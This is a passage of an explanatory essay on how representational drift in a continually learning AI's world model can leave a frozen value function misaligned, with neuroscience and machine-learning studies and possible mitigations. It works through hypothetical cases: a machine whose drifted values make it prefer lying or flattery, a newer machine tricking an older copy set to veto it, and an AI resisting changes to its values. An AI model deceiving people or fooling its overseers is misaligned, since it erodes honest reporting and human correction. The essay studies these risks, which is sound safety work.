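| 60 degrees | (0.5, 0.87) | −0.37 | (−0.87, 0.5) | −1.37 |
| 120 degrees | (−0.5, 0.87) | −1.37 | (−0.87, −0.5) | −0.37 |

After a rotation of 60 degrees, the machine still prefers honesty to dishonesty, but if silence scores 0, it will say nothing. After 120 degrees, it prefers to lie. In both cases *w* is unchanged, and the machine's codes may hold as much information about honesty as before, because a rotation preserves every distance and angle between them.

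Learning can rotate a code without changing any predictions if the next layer of the world model adjusts its weights to match. No prediction error then pushes the code back. The frozen value function, however, cannot adjust to the rotation. *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior* (2025) points out that a rotation can completely reorganise what single neurons respond to without affecting behaviour. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses simple networks whose weights wander at random among settings that all compute the same function. In these networks, a readout trained on the initial representation quickly gets worse, although the network's output never changes.

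Real representations have thousands of dimensions, where a random rotation would usually bring the frozen value function's scores close to zero instead of reversing them. The scores would then be closer to random than to systematically harmful, but this is still a concern because a powerful machine would act on them. Byrnes considers the possibility that a frozen desire for human flourishing might end up pointing at something arbitrary as the world model changes.

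### How much do representations move?

Over days or weeks, neurons can change how they respond to something familiar even though the animal's behaviour stays the same. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. In one experiment, trained mice ran through the same virtual maze day after day while researchers recorded from the posterior parietal cortex, a region that helps to guide movement. *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout* (Micou and O'Leary, 2026) shows two of these neurons over 14 days. One gradually changed where in the maze it fired most, and the other switched abruptly from one stable place to another.

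Drift is common but not universal. *The dynamics of neural codes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024) cites evidence of drift in the hippocampus and in parietal, olfactory and visual cortex, but also recordings from mouse motor cortex and the zebra finch forebrain in which activity stayed stable for weeks. *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time* (2023) reports drift in people.

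Marks and Goard (2021), in *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex*, found that the same V1 neurons could keep their tuning to simple patterns while their responses to natural scenes drifted. A concept like honesty is presumably more like a natural scene than a simple pattern, so stable tuning for simple features may be only weak evidence that such a concept would stay stable.

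*Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* (2026) reviews several theories that treat drift as a by-product of continued learning. In one, storing new memories keeps overwriting synapses, which gradually changes the activity for old memories. If this is right, a machine that never stops learning will have trouble avoiding drift. But *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* (2025) proposes a mechanism that does not require synapses to change, so the cause of drift is still uncertain.

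Representations drift in artificial networks too. In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) followed 169 elements of Python, such as the word "for", through the training of a small language model, and identified the 5% of units that responded most strongly to each. For 16 of the elements, grammar constrains what comes next, and the model's predictions there mostly stopped improving within the first 4% of training. But the set of strongest-responding units kept changing throughout training for all 169 elements.

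By the end of training, only 14% of the units in a typical early set still belonged to the current set. Removing the current units raised the model's prediction error by 0.40 nats more than removing a random set of the same size. Removing the early units raised it by 0.14 nats more than a random set did, a difference Wilam could not distinguish statistically from zero. A value function that relied on the early units would probably have lost most of its signal, even though the model had become no worse at Python.

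The drift slowed as training went on. It also slowed for every element in a branch of training where the learning rate fell, though the training data changed at the same time. Lowering the learning rate would be of limited help in a machine that has to keep learning.

*The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) comes closer to testing the proposal. Agents with a world model learned several tasks in turn while also training on replayed experience from earlier tasks. The reward predictor kept training along with the world model and could still detect success on the old tasks. Frozen parts got worse as the representation they relied on changed. There were only three runs, but the result matches what the rotation example predicts. Without replay, new learning completely overwrote the old representations.

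### How can a readout keep up?

Animals keep behaving sensibly while their neurons drift, so either the drift is harmless or something compensates for it. Some drift is harmless. With *w* = (1, −1), adding the same amount to both numbers does not change the score, so the code for an honest report could move from (1, 0) to (3, 2) and still score 1. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (Rule et al., 2020) discusses the idea that much of the drift in brains occurs in directions that the readout ignores. A large population of neurons has many such directions.

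A readout can also adapt. Micou and O'Leary simulated neurons that each responded most strongly to one direction, which changed from day to day. A fixed readout eventually did no better than chance. An adaptive readout tracked which neurons were active together. If a neuron that used to fire with the "north" group began firing with the "east" group, the adaptive readout reassigned it to "east". It had no access to the true direction after the first day, yet it stayed accurate long after the fixed readout had failed.

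It eventually failed because each day's estimate built on the previous day's and the errors accumulated. It lasted longer with more neurons, and when a few neurons made large jumps rather than all of them shifting slightly, because a jump is harder to mistake for noise. In data from mice, Micou and O'Leary attributed about 74% of the changes in parietal cortex and 58% of those in V1 to jumps. They suggest that artificial networks might be easier to read if training concentrated its changes in a few places.

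An adaptive readout receives only neural activity, so it can't always distinguish a change in the code from a change in the world. This ambiguity is serious for a value function. For example, the activity for a machine's "honest" reports might begin to resemble the activity for flattery. If the code has drifted, the value function should adapt to it. But if the reports have become more flattering, a value function that adapted to them would come to rate flattery as good.

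### What old rewards leave behind

Even a value function that tracked every rotation perfectly could assign different values only to things the features distinguish. Suppose a machine's early rewards came from people who could not check its reports. A convincing report earned the same reward whether it was true or false, so the machine, which had limited capacity, gave both kinds the code (1, 0). If its designers now want it to value only the true ones, true and false reports will get the same score whatever *w* they choose, like the clean and contaminated water that successor features could not distinguish.

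Uneven precision would be harder to notice. If a system devoted 75 units to one stimulus and 25 to another because of old stakes, a new value function that depends mostly on the second would have to use the noisier measurement. Old priorities might also persist, as they did in the people who kept looking at a colour after the fruit it signalled had lost its advantage.

Freezing the value function also does not stop values from influencing knowledge. The frozen values still affect what the machine reads, explores and thinks about, so its world model will keep learning most about whatever those values favour.

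Designers could find out which problem they have by training a new readout on the machine's current features. If the new readout separates true reports from false ones, the features still contain the information and the old readout no longer matches them. If even a very flexible readout fails with plenty of examples, the features probably lack the distinction, and adjusting the value function won't add it.

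### Freezing some of the features

The simplest way to protect a frozen readout is to stop the features it uses from changing. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, trained image-recognition networks on one task after another. Holding an old representation in place while the networks rehearsed earlier tasks reduced drift, but the networks learned later tasks less well. In the unrestrained networks, the broad grouping of images into classes persisted as the details changed, so a value function that relied on broad distinctions might need less protection.

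A designer could avoid restricting the world model by keeping a frozen copy of its features for the value function alone. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares frozen and changing features in a language model. The method adds a term to the reward, based on a network's representation of each prompt and answer. The trained model won 90.8% of comparisons in a test of answer quality when that representation came from a frozen copy, and 87.1% when it came from the model that was still learning. The frozen copy required no extra memory, because this kind of training already keeps one.

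However, the copy never learns anything new. Suppose the machine discovers that a chemical it once considered harmless causes cancer. The frozen copy still represents the chemical as harmless, so the frozen value function approves a plan to release it. This may be avoidable if the updated world model first predicts the consequences, such as people falling ill, in terms the old copy can represent. That would be harder for a kind of harm the old copy cannot represent.

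Byrnes considers a more drastic version, in which designers regularly start up an old copy of the entire machine and let it veto some of the current machine's decisions. He thinks this is reasonable but would not guarantee safety. The newer machine might learn to trick the older one, or the older one might hold back a successor that had changed for the better.

### Retraining the value function

Designers could instead let the features change and keep correcting the value function. In the code that rotated by 60 degrees, only *w* = (1.37, 0.37) restores the honest report's score of 1 and the dishonest report's score of −1. Two labelled examples are therefore enough to recover the original values, although both weights have to change. With 10,000 features, determining all the weights would take at least 10,000 independent examples, unless the designers could assume that most weights had barely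 changed.

Byrnes suggests showing the machine videos in which people have labelled certain moments, such as when somebody is being deceptive. The designers would train the value function on these labels and freeze it before the machine started work. He adds that the machine might have to watch more labelled videos from time to time so that its value function keeps up with its world model.

Because the recordings are fixed, the machine cannot get better labels by manipulating anyone. But a video of Alice deceiving Bob teaches it about other people's deception, whereas the designers want it to avoid deceiving people itself. A machine that disliked deception in general might try to stop everyone from lying, which Byrnes considers far more dangerous.

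Labelling the machine's own actions would avoid this problem, but it brings back the danger described in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, that the machine's desires will come to fit the flaws in its reward. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes says that updating such reactions and leaving them alone both seem unacceptable to him.

Storing examples instead of weights would partly solve this problem. *STABLE* (2026) considers classifiers that define a category by the average code of its examples and score a new item by how closely the direction of its code matches that of the average. If the designers stored a set of honest reports and had the machine encode them again whenever its features changed, the codes for the stored reports and any new report would rotate together, and the score would stay the same. The labels on the stored reports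 would not depend on anything the machine did later.

This works exactly only when all the codes rotate together. If learning moves some reports more than others, the scores change. The change may be justified, if the machine has discovered that some of the "honest" examples were misleading, or it may occur because a new task has distorted the features. The designers would still have to work out which had happened, and the old examples would be of little help in situations that nobody had thought of when choosing them.

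### Training without reward and auditing the features

A designer who worries about missing distinctions can train the representation without reward. This can reduce performance somewhat, as it did in the 100-unit example and a few of Stooke's Atari games. It also doesn't stop drift. The features of the model in Wilam's study kept shifting even though it was learning to predict text, without reward.

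Another option is to audit the features before relying on them. Auditors could collect pairs of cases that future values might need to distinguish, such as true reports and merely convincing ones, and test whether a readout can separate them. This does not interfere with learning, but it can reveal only the gaps that auditors test for.

A broader audit might list everything the features represent. Du and colleagues built a dictionary of a language model's features and kept it fixed while the model went through reinforcement learning. The overlap between the features active in the original and trained models fell steadily to about 72%. The dictionary described the trained model almost as well as it described the original, but it left more than half of the variation in activity unexplained in both, so an auditor who didn't find a distinction in the dictionary could not conclude that the model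 lacked it.

In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes warns against relying on audits of this kind. Some of what a machine learns may be as hard to describe as a charismatic salesperson's unspoken habits, and auditors could have millions of entries to examine. They would also have to keep pausing the machine to check what it had learned since the last audit, and a less careful competitor that never paused would get ahead.

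### How much separation is enough?

In *Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes predicts that there will be no practical way to build an AGI whose desires have no effect on its beliefs. If a machine can direct its own thinking towards whatever seems worth learning, its desires will influence what it thinks about, which makes it susceptible to motivated reasoning. He doubts that a machine without this ability could do innovative science as well as people do. He gives GPT-4 as an example of a system that lacks it, although newer language models that plan their own searches seem closer to having it.

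He also thinks the effect may not matter much, because a sufficiently capable machine would recognise that accurate beliefs are useful and would learn habits that correct for its biases. He half-jokingly suggests sending it to rationality classes for people, though he thinks it would probably sign itself up.

This optimism is hard to square with a frozen value function. In Byrnes's account, people often learn the habit of checking their beliefs through reinforcement learning, as they learn to pack an umbrella. A machine with a frozen value function could not come to like checking its beliefs in this way. It would need to have learned the habit before the freeze, or to work out each time that checking would serve its goals. Designers could let it keep learning which ways of thinking are worthwhile, but that would give its values another way to change. Accurate beliefs would not repair a drifted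 readout either, because a machine could know that its designers wanted honesty and still not value it.

Some people think imperfect separation could be good enough. A commenter on Byrnes's plan argues that an AI might naturally preserve the behaviour it currently endorses and so resist drift in its values. This seems plausible for a change the AI can anticipate, such as a proposed edit to its code. The argument is less convincing for gradual drift, because the AI would be judging its values with the same readout that had drifted.

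Wentworth's research suggests a different reason for optimism. He argues that many useful concepts capture information that is repeated throughout the environment. For example, light meters anywhere in a city can show whether it is daytime, so learners with very different rewards should all form that concept. If the things people care about are also repeated in this way, a system trained on old rewards will lack few of the concepts it needs, and designers will be able to find a concept again after the system starts representing it differently. But honesty may be harder to identify than daytime.

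The tolerable error also depends on how many options the machine considers. In the rotation example, the machine preferred honesty until the code had turned by 90 degrees, but it had only two reports to choose from. Suppose instead that it has many equally good options, and drift adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each score. On average, the chosen option's score will be too high by about 0.15 if there are ten options and about 0.49 if there are a million. A value function that is accurate enough to compare a few plans may therefore not be accurate enough to search through millions.
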